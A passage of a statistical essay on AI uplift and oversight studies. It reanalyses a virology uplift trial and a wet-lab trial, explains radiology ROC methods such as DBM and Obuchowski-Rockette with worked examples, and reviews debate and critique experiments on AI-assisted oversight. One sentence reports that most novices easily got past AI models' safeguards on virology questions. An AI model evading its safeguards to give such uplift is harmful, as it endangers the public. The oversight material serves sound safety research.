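That makes about 390 answers, or 39 per person. Participants alternated between working with and without AI on each question, in a fixed rather than random order. They took each new question from the set with the fewest completed so far. In the AI condition, they could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

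The 47 people with scientific training did three coding tasks and Long-Form Virology, with about 15 people on each. The researchers assigned the AI and no-AI conditions at random. Average scores were 0.28 with AI and 0.05 without on Long-Form Virology, and 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without on the coding task about DNA fragments. On another coding task, nobody in either group scored any points.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with an expert baseline. On the virology test, for instance, the novices averaged 0.28 and the experts 0.22. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes, so the comparison doesn't show who would do better with equal time.

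The study reports that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, one of its most alarming figures. The study had 57 participants, but no total of 57 or fewer fits all the percentages reported for this group. A total of 77 does, which would make this figure 69 out of 77. Zhang and colleagues probably counted each person once per question set, so someone who worked on six sets could count six times. The true share of people could be higher or lower than 89.6%.

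### The headline of 4.16

According to the abstract, novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The results section describes the interval as one for an odds ratio and reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Those rates are consistent with an odds ratio of about 4, but they differ by a factor of only about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues' summary on Scale's website repeats "4.16 times more accurate" without mentioning odds.

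When success is rare, the two ratios are close, so the error is modest here. It would be serious if people often succeeded without AI. With p₀ for the success rate without AI,

risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × odds ratio)

and the same odds ratio of 4.16 gives these results:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 |
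| 80% | 94% | 1.2 |

Success rates are the easiest results to use when assessing danger. If the rate without AI is 5%, the odds ratio interval of 2.63 to 6.87 corresponds to a rate of 12% to 27% with AI.

Zhang and colleagues don't state which model produced their headline result. An appendix describes a mixed model with random intercepts for participants and questions and a random participant slope. However, they used it to analyse features of what people wrote, such as signs of frustration and length, and found that answers written with AI were about 38 words longer. As described, this model could hardly have produced the headline result, because it keeps only questions with at least five contributors, and most of the written questions had two.

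If that model failed to converge, they tried other fitting algorithms, then removed the participant slope, and then fell back on an ordinary regression with fixed effects for questions and cluster-robust standard errors. Writing down the order is good practice, but simplifying the model changes what the results support. Without the slope, the interval doesn't account for differences between people in how much AI helps them. With fixed effects for questions, the conclusion applies only to the questions asked. A reader would need to know which step produced each result.

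The higher of the two headline figures, 5% and 17%, can't be a plain average. With AI, the ten non-scientists averaged between 25% and 42% on five of the six written sets. Even if they had scored zero on the sixth, World Class Biology, their average across all the questions would be about 29%. The 17% is probably a logistic model's estimate for a typical question, which would be lower than the average for the reason explained earlier. Zhang and colleagues say only that the figures come "after adjusting for variability". They did convert the model's results into average differences in percentage points for the yes-or-no features of people's writing, and the same conversion would have made the headline figures much easier to use.

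### What ten people can say about novices

The written part of the study supports conclusions about similar questions much better than conclusions about other people. It has 206 questions, so differences in how much AI helps on each one hardly matter. But it has only ten participants, and readers can't tell from the headline interval whether it allows for differences in how much AI helped each of them.

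The headline estimate has a standard error of about 0.245 on the log-odds scale. If the true log odds ratio varies between novices with a standard deviation of s, sampling ten of them adds s²/10 to the variance and raises the cut-off from 1.96 to about 2.26. With s at 0.5, the interval for the odds ratio widens to between 2.2 and 8.0. With s at 1, the interval runs from 1.7 to 10.3, but that is a large value of s, which would mean AI hinders about one novice in thirteen.

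So the evidence that AI helped people like these on average is strong, and the estimate of how much it helped is rough.

Ten people are also too few to learn much about unusual novices. If a quarter of all novices gained nothing from AI, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. These ten were not a random sample, and "novice" was a loose term. One person who answered a LAB-Bench question without AI wrote that they had drawn on past laboratory work, which matters more in a group of ten than in a group of 150.

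The most useful addition would be each of the ten participants' success rates with and without AI. If all ten did better with AI, readers could see that no single person produced the result. The probability of all ten changing in the same direction by chance is about 1 in 500.

### The pooled model of the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues observed only nine successes on their main outcome, so they used a Bayesian logistic model of all five tasks to extract more information from the data. The model includes a separate difficulty and AI effect for each task, and a skill level for each participant.

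The model partially pools the AI effects, treating them as draws from a common distribution and pulling each estimate towards the average. The pull is strongest for tasks with little data. The estimate for the RNA task, which had 13 successes in total, therefore depends far more on the other tasks than the estimate for cell culture, which had 95.

They compared four versions of the model by predicting each outcome from a fit that left it out. Adding participant skill greatly improved the predictions, raising the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the 765 actual outcomes from about 62% to about 67%. Part of that improvement probably reflects the rules of the trial, since anyone who failed at cell culture couldn't go on to produce virus. Partial pooling hardly changed the fit, so we can't tell from the data whether the five tasks share a similar uplift.

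The risk ratio of 1.42 for a new task (0.74 to 2.62) comes from the chosen version of the model, which includes participant skill and partial pooling. Given the model and its priors, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range, and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1. For the three core tasks, the probability that AI helps is 77.8%.

Five tasks provide little information about how much uplift varies between tasks, as a rough calculation shows. The odds ratios computed from the success counts are 1.3 for pipetting, 1.8 for cell culture, 0.8 for cloning, 1.7 for virus production and 1.6 for RNA measurement. Cochran's Q, a standard measure of their spread, is 2.3. If AI had the same effect on every task, chance alone would produce a Q of about 4 (somewhat less here, because the same people did all five tasks). The simplest estimate of the variation between tasks is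 therefore zero, and an ordinary mixed model might well have produced a singular fit.

The same method gives a 95% interval from zero to about 0.8 for the standard deviation of the log odds ratio across tasks. If the standard deviation is zero, AI helps equally on every task of this kind. If it is 0.8 and the typical odds ratio is 1.4, AI hinders novices on about a third of tasks and multiplies their odds of success by more than five on about one in twenty. Five tasks are too few to distinguish these situations, which have very different implications for safety.

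The upper limit of 2.62 must therefore depend heavily on the prior for that spread. Hong and colleagues describe their priors as weakly informative and report that the pooled estimate is similar under all four versions of the model, which is reassuring about the average. Refitting the chosen version with a wider prior on the spread would be a more useful check on the prediction for a new task, because it would show how far the upper limit moves.

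The prediction also requires guessing how hard the new task would be. An odds ratio of 1.5 means a risk ratio of about 1.1 on a task like pipetting, where 78% succeed without AI, and about 1.45 on a task like RNA measurement, where 7% succeed without AI. A team with a particular task in mind could use its own estimate of the success rate without AI, which would give a more relevant answer than the ratio for a "typical" task.

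The five tasks also provide overlapping evidence about uplift. The risk ratio for virus production is 1.54 in AI's favour, but more people in the AI arm had passed cell culture and so had the chance to try. Of those who had passed, 14 of 53 with AI and 9 of 42 without it went on to produce virus, a ratio of about 1.2. This comparison could be biased, because the people who passed cell culture with AI may differ from those who passed without it. But it suggests that much of the apparent uplift in virus production is the cell culture result counted again.

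## Analysing detection accuracy with the DBM and Obuchowski-Rockette methods

The mixed models in the previous section need a score for each answer. In a detection study, people say how confident they are that something is present, such as a tumour in a scan or a hidden flaw in a program. Researchers usually turn all of one person's ratings into a single number, the area under the ROC curve. That number belongs to a whole set of cases, so the analysis needs another way to allow for the choice of cases. Radiologists mostly use two methods. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz published the first (DBM) in 1992, and Obuchowski and Rockette published the second in 1995. Both can support conclusions about new readers and new cases. ("Reader" and "case" are radiology's words for participant and task.)

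### The ROC curve and its area

Suppose a reviewer rates six programs from 1 (surely clean) to 5 (surely flawed). The three flawed programs get 5, 4 and 2, and the three clean ones get 3, 2 and 1. How many flaws the reviewer catches depends on how high a rating has to be before they raise an alarm:

| Raise an alarm at | Flaws caught (sensitivity) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
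| 4 or more | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 3 or more | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 2 or more | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 1 or more | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the second column against the third. Metz, in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*, calls it the most comprehensive description of diagnostic accuracy available, because it shows every combination of sensitivity and specificity that a test can provide. (Specificity is the share of clean cases that don't set off a false alarm.)

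The area under this curve is 0.83, which is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed program gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. The example has nine pairs of a flawed and a clean program. The reviewer rates the flawed program higher in seven, the same in one and lower in one, which gives 7.5/9, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

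The area measures how well a reviewer tells flawed programs from clean ones, regardless of how willing they are to raise an alarm. If AI help only made the reviewer more suspicious of every program, they would catch more flaws and raise more false alarms, but the order of their ratings would stay the same, and so would the area. In a study that counted only the flaws caught, this extra suspicion would look like uplift.

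However, the area under the ROC curve includes performance at alarm thresholds that nobody would use. It can also increase without any improvement in decisions. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* reports a modest gain in area from AI help but no significant change in diagnostic accuracy. A safety team that can investigate only a few alarms a day should care more about how many flaws people catch at a low false-alarm rate. The software that Smith and Hillis describe in *MRMCaov for R User Guide* can analyse sensitivity at a chosen specificity, or the area under only part of the curve.

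If participants answer only yes or no, the curve has one point between its two ends, and the area under it is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Confidence ratings make the area worth calculating because they give the curve more points.

### Why an ordinary mixed model doesn't apply

The reviewer's area under the ROC curve is 0.83, but no single program has an area, because the number comes from comparing flawed programs with clean ones. *Stephen L. Hillis, PhD*, the University of Iowa's announcement of a talk by the statistician who did most to develop these methods, gives this as the reason a conventional mixed model with random readers and patients won't work. Such a model includes an effect for each case, which requires an outcome value for each case.

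Sensitivity and specificity don't have this problem, since each yes-or-no answer is right or wrong. The breast ultrasound study used the Obuchowski-Rockette method for the area and logistic mixed models for sensitivity and specificity. *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions*, a dental X-ray study, used the radiology methods for all three measures. Either choice is defensible if the team makes it in advance.

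### The DBM method, step by step

DBM gets round the problem by creating an artificial score for each case. For one reader in one condition, the analyst calculates the area from all K cases, then leaves out one case and calculates it again. The pseudovalue for that case is

pseudovalue = K × (area with all cases) − (K − 1) × (area without this case)

This is the jackknife, a general technique for estimating how much a statistic depends on each observation. For the six programs it gives:

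| Program left out | Area without it | Pseudovalue |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, rated 5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Flawed, rated 4 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Flawed, rated 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Clean, rated 3 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Clean, rated 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Clean, rated 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The pseudovalues average 0.83, which is the reviewer's area under the ROC curve. The flawed program that the reviewer rated 2 has the lowest pseudovalue, because removing it would raise the area to 1.

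After repeating this for every reader in both conditions, the analyst has a complete table of scores by condition, reader and case, and can run a three-way analysis of variance on it. The analysis produces mean squares, which measure how much the scores vary for each reason. In radiology's notation, T is the test (the condition), R the reader and C the case. MS(T) measures the difference between the conditions' averages, MS(TR) how much that difference varies between readers, and MS(TC) how much it varies between cases. MS(TRC) measures what remains. The test statistic is

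F = MS(T) / [MS(TR) + max(MS(TC) − MS(TRC), 0)]

The denominator is the average value MS(T) would have if the conditions were equally good. Chance differences from both readers and cases contribute to it. MS(TR) and MS(TC) each include the leftover variation, so the formula subtracts it once.

### The objection to pseudovalues

Analysis of variance assumes that the scores for different cases are independent once the model has accounted for readers and conditions. Pseudovalues are not independent, because each one depends on the ratings of all the other cases. If the reviewer had given the worst-rated clean program a 1 instead of a 3, the pseudovalue of the flawed program rated 2 would rise from 0 to 0.67, even though its own rating stayed the same.

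*Chapter 20 Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, from an online textbook, supports this criticism. It reports Hillis's view that DBM "works" but lacks firm statistical foundations, and adds that DBM works only for the empirical area, which is calculated by counting pairs as above.

*Recent Developments in the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz (DBM) Procedure for Multireader ROC Study Analysis*, by Hillis and Berbaum, describes two other faults in early versions of DBM. The method could estimate an accuracy outside the possible range. It also relied too often on the data to choose which terms to drop from the model, which moved the false-positive rate away from its intended level. Rescaling the pseudovalues fixed the first fault, and dropping fewer terms helped with the second.

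### The Obuchowski-Rockette method

Obuchowski and Rockette start from one accuracy estimate per reader and condition. With five readers and two conditions, the data for the analysis are ten areas. The model is

area = condition + reader + condition-by-reader + error

The error is the difference between the area a reader got on these cases and the area the same reader would get on a very large number of cases. It has variance Var. Everyone read the same cases, so an easy set raises several areas at once, and the errors are correlated. The method describes this with three covariances:

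| Covariance | Which two areas it links | Why they move together |
|---|---|---|
| Cov1 | Same reader, different conditions | The cases suited this reader, with or without AI |
| Cov2 | Different readers, same condition | The cases were easy for people in this condition |
| Cov3 | Different readers, different conditions | The cases were easy for everyone |

Cov3 reflects luck that affects both conditions equally, so it cancels out of the comparison. Cov2 − Cov3 reflects luck that everyone in one condition shares but the other condition doesn't, and this does affect the comparison. For example, a set of cases might happen to contain many flaws of the kind that the AI model is good at spotting. If the outcome were a plain average score, Cov2 − Cov3 would equal V_CT/K in the variance model used earlier.

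The ten areas alone can't reveal these covariances, since the study has only one set of cases. The analyst estimates them from the individual ratings, usually with the jackknife: leave out each case in turn, recalculate all ten areas, and see which ones rise and fall together. With J readers, the test is then

F = MS(T) / [MS(TR) + max(J(Cov2 − Cov3), 0)]

where the mean squares now come from the areas themselves. The original version lacked the max, so the denominator could be negative when Cov3 happened to come out larger than Cov2.

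Hillis, Obuchowski and colleagues (2005) showed in *A comparison of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods* that the two methods give identical results if they use the same accuracy measure, covariance estimator and degrees of freedom, even though they look very different. Dividing DBM's mean squares by the number of cases gives the Obuchowski-Rockette mean squares, and J(Cov2 − Cov3) equals [MS(TC) − MS(TRC)]/K. DBM is therefore one way of calculating the Obuchowski-Rockette test with jackknife covariances, and the test doesn't need the pseudovalues to be independent. The choice between them depends mostly on software, though the Obuchowski-Rockette form is easier to justify and to extend to other designs.

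### Hillis's degrees of freedom

To turn F into a p-value, the analyst needs the degrees of freedom of its denominator, which reflect how precisely the study estimates that denominator. With two conditions, Obuchowski and Rockette used J − 1, or only 4 for five readers. This made the test far too cautious. *Chapter 20 Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* reports a simulation of 2,000 studies in which the conditions were equally good. A 5% test should have rejected the null hypothesis in about 100 of them, but this one rejected it in none. The chapter also reports that, around 2001, the imaging scientist Robert Wagner doubted that anyone could run a study as large as the published sample-size tables required.

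Hillis's replacement, which he examined in *A comparison of denominator degrees of freedom methods* (2007), is

degrees of freedom = (J − 1) × [MS(TR) + max(J(Cov2 − Cov3), 0)]² / MS(TR)²

Only the precision of MS(TR) is limited by the small number of readers. The covariance term is estimated from the cases, which are usually numerous, so the denominator is estimated more precisely when that term makes up more of it. If Cov2 − Cov3 is zero or negative, the formula gives J − 1 again. In simulations with the new degrees of freedom, the test rejected a true null hypothesis 5% of the time, as intended.

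### Five radiologists and 114 patients

Hillis, Obuchowski and Berbaum, in *Power Estimation for Multireader ROC Methods*, apply the method to a study by Carolyn Van Dyke and colleagues. Five radiologists looked for a tear in the wall of the aorta in 114 patients, 45 of whom had one. They rated every patient twice, once from moving "cine" MRI images and once from still "spin-echo" images. In an uplift study, the two conditions would be working without and with AI. These are the areas:

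| Radiologist | Cine | Spin-echo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.934 | 0.952 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.891 | 0.926 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.908 | 0.930 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.841 | 0.943 | 0.102 |
| Mean | 0.910 | 0.950 | 0.040 |

With two conditions, MS(T) is J/2 times the squared average difference, and MS(TR) is half the variance of the five differences. The jackknife gives Var = 0.001394, Cov1 = 0.000352, Cov2 = 0.000347 and Cov3 = 0.000221. So

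MS(T) = 2.5 × 0.040² = 0.00400

MS(TR) = 0.00062

J(Cov2 − Cov3) = 5 × 0.000125 = 0.00063

F = 0.00400 / (0.00062 + 0.00063) = 3.21

degrees of freedom = 4 × (0.00125 / 0.00062)² ≈ 16

The p-value is 0.092. The standard error is the square root of (2/J × the denominator), about 0.022, which gives a 95% interval for the difference from −0.007 to 0.087. The paper prints the upper limit as 0.092, but its formula gives 0.087. For the same data, DBM's mean squares are 0.456 for T, 0.071 for TR, 0.176 for TC and 0.105 for TRC, which also give an F of 3.21.

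With the original 4 degrees of freedom, the p-value would have been 0.15. An ordinary paired t-test on the five differences gives 0.064, but it treats the cases as fixed, so its result applies only to these 114 patients.

Radiologist 5 accounts for half the total difference, which the average doesn't show. The method assumes that every area has the same error variance, but the jackknife estimates range from zero, for radiologist 4's perfect spin-echo score, to 0.0062, for radiologist 3's cine score. The latter alone contributes 44% of the averaged Var. AI studies could easily have the same problem if some participants get nearly everything right, so the separate estimates are worth checking before trusting the average.

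### From the pilot to a full study

The covariances also allow a power calculation for a larger study. Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference d of 0.05 with 8 readers and 240 cases. Let V_TR be the variance of the condition-by-reader effect, which is half the variance of readers' true gains, and let K* be the number of cases in the pilot. The noncentrality parameter, which is the square of the effect divided by its standard error, is

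noncentrality = (J/2) × d² / {V_TR + (K*/K) × [Var − Cov1 + (J − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]}

The factor K*/K shrinks the errors that come from using a limited set of cases. It does not apply to V_TR, because adding cases doesn't make readers' true gains more alike.

The pilot's estimate of V_TR was negative, and the simplest response is to use zero. Then

noncentrality = 4 × 0.0025 / {0.475 × [0.001042 + 7 × 0.000125]} = 10.98

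The denominator has about 31 degrees of freedom, and the power is 89%. A repeat of the pilot, with 5 readers and 114 cases, would have about 45% power.

Zero would mean that everyone gains equally from the better images, which is hard to believe. *Power Estimation for Multireader ROC Methods* suggests asking how far apart two readers' gains could plausibly be. If the gap between two randomly chosen readers would be under 0.04 in 95% of cases, V_TR is about (0.04/3.92)², or 0.0001, and the power falls to 86%. With few readers, this small change has a much larger effect. The table shows how many cases give 80% power:

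| Readers | Cases if V_TR = 0 | Cases if V_TR = 0.0001 | Total readings if V_TR = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 559 | 1,898 | 11,388 |
| 4 | 343 | 491 | 3,928 |
| 5 | 266 | 330 | 3,300 |
| 6 | 225 | 263 | 3,156 |
| 8 | 183 | 203 | 3,248 |
| 10 | 162 | 174 | 3,480 |
| 15 | 136 | 142 | 4,260 |

Going from three readers to four reduces the total number of readings needed by more than 7,000. Beyond about six readers, each extra reader still reduces the number of cases needed, but the total number of readings starts to rise. Even a study with unlimited readers would need about 90 cases, because all the readers see the same cases and adding readers doesn't average out the chance variation in which cases were sampled.

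A more even mix of cases might also help. With 8 readers and V_TR at zero, using equal numbers of patients with and without a tear lowers the estimate from 183 cases to 122. That reduction is based on ten artificial datasets, which the researchers made by resampling the 45 patients with tears. Var ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0012 across these datasets, so I wouldn't rely on such a large reduction when planning a study.

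### How far to trust the calculation

Hillis and Schartz analysed the same ratings in the same way, except that they calculated the areas by counting pairs, where the power paper had fitted smooth curves. The average difference became 0.044, the p-value became 0.052, and the estimate of V_TR was 0.0002 instead of negative. A new study with five readers would need 213 cases, compared with 266 or 330 in the power paper. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough, because under these estimates an unlimited number of cases would give only about 60% power.

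So two reasonable analyses of one pilot can differ by more than a hundred cases. In their power paper, Hillis and his co-authors say that the variability of power estimates needs more research, and that a pilot must resemble the planned study in conditions, readers' expertise and choice of cases. This advice is hard to follow when the planned study tests a new AI model, because the model is a new condition.

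The variation in gains between people is probably the least transferable figure. Experienced radiologists comparing two kinds of scan may all gain about the same, but novices using a chatbot may not, because some will question it well and others will believe whatever it tells them. If the gains of the middle 95% of participants span 0.20, for example from −0.05 to 0.15, V_TR is about 0.0013. With 240 cases and the aorta study's other figures, detecting an average gain of 0.05 would then take about 19 participants, compared with 7 if V_TR were 0.0001.

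A team with no pilot has to assume values. Hillis and Schartz give a formula by Obuchowski for the error variance of the area:

Var = 0.0099 × exp(−a²/2) × [(5a² + 8) + (a² + 8)/R] / n

Here n is the number of cases with the flaw or disease, R is the number of cases without it divided by n, and a is √2 times the normal quantile of the expected area (the quantile is 1.04 for an area of 0.85). With 100 cases of each kind, Var is 0.00098 for an expected area of 0.85 and 0.0015 for 0.65, so a study needs more cases to reach the same precision when its participants find the task hard.

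For Cov1, Hillis and Schartz cite 20 radiology studies in which the correlation between one reader's errors in two conditions ranged from 0.35 to 0.59. All 20 were subsets of two original studies, so they are weaker evidence than 20 independent studies would be. The correlation was 0.25 in the power paper's analysis of the aorta data. It was 0.95 in a study of computer-aided breast cancer detection that *Multi-reader ROC Studies with Split-plot Designs* re-analyses, perhaps because the software seldom changed anyone's rating. The errors in that study cancelled so well that an average gain of only 0.0076 came close to significance. Cautious planners should assume a low correlation, and teams that finish a study should publish their covariances, which Hillis and Schartz say rarely happens.

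### When the methods suit AI studies

The methods suit studies in which people judge many short cases, the researchers know the correct answer for each one, and everyone judges the same cases with and without AI. Medical AI studies often use this design. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, for instance, used DBM to compare cardiologists' accuracy with and without AI. Experiments on AI-assisted oversight could use the same design if reviewers rated how confident they were that an answer was wrong.

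*Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* describes the usual multi-reader study as having 4 to 10 readers, 25 to 100 cases with the disease and a similar number without it. The laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran had 153 people but only five tasks. Leaving out one of five tasks at a time would give almost no information about tasks in general. The participants also had nothing to detect, because a cell culture grows or dies and there are no "clean" cultures on which they could raise a false alarm. A mixed model of success is the right tool for such trials.

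Memory is also an obstacle to repeating tasks. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* notes that radiologists often wait at least a month before reading a case again. Few AI studies could wait that long, because the model might change in the meantime.

A counterbalanced design, in which two groups have AI for different cases and nobody sees a case twice, removes the need to wait between readings. But it violates the assumption that the covariance is the same for every pair of readers, because two readers have AI for the same cases only if they are in the same group. Analysing the data as though everyone had read every case both with and without AI would give the wrong standard error. The team should use a method that accounts for which cases each reader read with AI and which without.

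Separate arms are possible but require more readings. Using the aorta study's estimates, Hillis and Schartz calculated that 80% power would take 10 readers in each condition and 135 cases, or 2,700 readings. With the same readers working in both conditions, it would take eight readers and 134 cases, or 2,144 readings. The method for separate arms originally required the same number of readers in each arm. Hillis and Soh (2023), in a conference paper, removed that requirement to compare 53 Australian and 15 Singaporean radiologists, so the method can also be used when more people drop out of one arm than the other.

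### Splitting the cases between groups

Statisticians had formally derived the Obuchowski-Rockette method only for studies in which everyone reads everything. *A Marginal-Mean ANOVA Approach for Analyzing Multireader Multicase Radiological Imaging Data* (2014) gave it a more general basis. The most useful extension for AI studies is probably to split-plot designs in which people read every case in their block both with and without AI. *Multi-reader ROC Studies with Split-plot Designs* compares several ways of using similar resources:

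| Design | Readers | Cases | Readings per reader | Total readings | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everything | 6 | 60 | 120 | 720 | 0.83 |
| Everyone reads everything | 6 | 120 | 240 | 1,440 | 1.16 |
| Two blocks | 6 | 120 | 120 | 720 | 1.00 |
| Three blocks | 9 | 120 | 80 | 720 | 1.20 |
| Four blocks | 12 | 120 | 60 | 720 | 1.33 |
| Separate readers in each condition | 12 | 120 | 120 | 1,440 | 0.90 |

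For the same 720 readings, six readers in two blocks do better than six who all read the same 60 cases, because the study covers twice as many cases. Four blocks do better still, with only 60 readings per person, but the study needs 12 people. Chen, Gong and Gallas (2018), in *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies*, reach the same conclusion mathematically and note that the design needs more cases whose true status has been verified. Verification may require biopsies in radiology, but extra cases may be easy to produce in an AI study where researchers plant the flaws themselves, which makes the design more attractive there.

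The split-plot paper also describes a study that could test four computer aids at once. Four groups of nine readers would all read the same four blocks of 50 patients, each block both with and without an aid. The aids would rotate so that each group uses every aid on one block and each block is read with all four aids. A team could compare four AI models this way without recruiting a separate arm for each.

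### Missing readings and software

Real studies rarely end with complete data, and the available programs differ in how they handle the gaps.

| Software | What it can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| MRMCaov, for R | Obuchowski-Rockette tests of the area, sensitivity, specificity and other measures, with readers or cases fixed if desired | With missing or nested readings, users must choose jackknife or "unbiased" covariances, not the DeLong method |
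| iMRMC, for R | Tests for any pattern of readings, including missing ones | Handles the empirical area, right-or-wrong answers and score differences, but not areas from fitted curves |
| Multireader sample size program | Power for five designs, from pilot data or assumed values | Compares only two conditions, and assumes balanced groups |

*iMRMC* (Gallas, 2023) uses U-statistics, which build the variance directly from comparisons between pairs of cases. This makes it the natural choice for a counterbalanced study in which each person sees each case once. When several methods apply, the choice between them matters less. In the breast cancer example, three methods for split-plot data gave p-values between 0.064 and 0.079, and their power was almost the same in simulations.

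If the outcome is a score on a scale rather than an area under the ROC curve, the extension by Wen and Gallas applies. They warn that with unbalanced data, Type III sums of squares, a common software default, can give unreliable estimates of the variance components.

All these methods assume that readings are missing for reasons unrelated to the answers. If people working without AI skip the programs they find hardest, their measured accuracy will be too high and the measured uplift too small. Asking participants to rate every case, even if they have to guess, prevents most of this bias.

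## Testing whether AI help improves human oversight

AI models increasingly produce answers, programs and records of their own actions that people struggle to check on their own. Oversight experiments test whether help from another AI lets people check this work better.

AI can help a person judge work or answers in several ways. An AI adviser gives its own verdict, perhaps with reasons or sources, and an AI critic lists faults in the work. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and the person picks one. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

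Radiologists do much the same when they use computer-aided detection. Software marks suspicious spots on a scan, the doctor decides which marks to believe, and researchers compare doctors' accuracy with and without the marks. A doctor who relies on the software may miss a tumour it left unmarked. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) trace this problem, which psychologists call automation bias, to research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, where operators followed automated recommendations even when their own judgement was correct.

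Detection software in radiology normally marks a given scan the same way every time, so its marks are in effect part of the case. A language model, however, can respond differently each time it gets the same question, so researchers have to choose whether to show every judge the same output or generate a new one for each.

### Early results on debate and code review

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. Greater skill in arguing made debate work better and consultancy work worse. Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that non-expert judges reached up to 88% accuracy in a similar set-up. The benefit seems to depend on the debaters knowing more than the judge, since experiments without that gap have had mixed results.

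OpenAI built CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code. Individual reviewers did better with CriticGPT than without it, but no better than CriticGPT alone.

A full debate may also be unnecessary. On code and logic tasks in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a single critique gave most of the benefit of a debate, as long as the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. But the judges were AI models, and people may not check a critique as carefully.

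### Three experiments with human judges

Three recent experiments handle repeated judges and questions differently. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested AI help with fact-checking. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate. The intervals in the table were calculated from the published percentages, counts and standard errors, and none accounts for repeated questions.

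| | Jain and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Ten separate groups of about 72 | 68 | 92 |
| Questions | 280 sentences from AI answers | 121 claims about COVID-19 | 100 pairs of statements on ten topics |
| Judgements per person | About 36, from a wider set of 611 sentences | About 7 consultancies and 9 debates | 1 |
| Comparison | AI search results and evidence against no AI | Debate against consultancy | After a debate against before it |
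| Accuracy | 73.3% against 67.3% | 70.1% against 60.0% | 57.6% against 41.3% |
| 95% interval for the gain | 1 to 11 points | 4 to 16 points | 7 to 26 points |
| Repeated judges | Random intercept | Random intercept in the regressions, but not in this interval | Avoided |
| Repeated questions | No term | No term | No term in the main test |

**Fact-checking.** Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model to search the web, quote evidence, reason about a sentence and judge whether it was accurate. Across 1,918 sentences, the model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. The experiment in the table used the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident, where it was right 60.5% of the time. Nine groups saw different parts of the model's output, and a tenth had no AI. Everyone could search the web. Only the group that saw search results and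 quoted evidence, without the model's reasoning or verdict, did significantly better than the group without AI (p = 0.023).

The missing term for sentences hardly matters here because the study used so many sentences. Even if the log odds ratio varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 1, the p-value would rise only to about 0.04. The number of comparisons is a bigger problem. If none of the nine kinds of help had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value as low as the original could be as high as 20%.

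The gain also disappeared in a later round. By then the raters had more practice, and without AI they got 74.1% of these sentences right. Evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the model's full output lowered their accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). That analysis had a random intercept for conversations but none for raters. Each rater judged only about four of these sentences on average, so the omission probably made little difference.

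**Debates about COVID-19.** In the study by Rahman and colleagues, half of the judges held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptical. They questioned the AI debaters or consultant over three rounds. The advantage of debate looks fairly secure, because its interval would widen only to about 3 to 18 points even if the advantage varied with a standard deviation of 20 points between claims and 10 points between judges. Based on the reported averages, about 68 people did consultancies and about 51 did debates, so the two sets of judges differed somewhat. However, their accuracy before any AI help was similar, at 61% and 63%.

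The study had no group without AI, so part of the 10-point gap between debate and consultancy comes from consultancy making judges less accurate. Compared with the judges' first answers, debate raised accuracy by 7 points and consultancy lowered it by about 1.

**Debates about science.** Carro and colleagues had each judge read one pre-written debate and answer the same question before and after it. Using one debate per judge avoids correlation between results from the same judge, but it requires more judges because each provides only one result. The 92 judges still shared ten topics, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft, and the main test treated their answers as independent.

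This study also lacked a group that answered twice without reading a debate. Both questions offered two options, so accuracy would have risen from 41% towards 50% if people who were unsure had guessed again. The final accuracy of 57.6% has an interval of about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The lack of improvement after consultancy doesn't by itself show that debate works better. The change in accuracy was 19 points more favourable after debate than after consultancy, with an interval of about 2 to 36 points before any correction for multiple comparisons.

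### When one AI error misleads every judge

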